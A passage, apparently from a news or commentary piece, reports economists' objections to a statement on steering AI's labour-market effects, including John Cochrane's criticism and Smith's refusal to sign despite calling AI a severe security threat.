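Other economists rejected the statement. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that it asks policymakers to act before they have any idea what they are doing, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Smith refused to sign because the statement proposes no policy, and he feared the organisers would later attach his name to one. He also thinks steering is nearly impossible, because inventors can't predict whether their inventions will replace workers or help them. Employment rates in the United States were about the same as before ChatGPT, so he suspects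 the best economic policy may be to do nothing. Yet in the same post he calls AI "a very severe security threat" and says governments must act on it.
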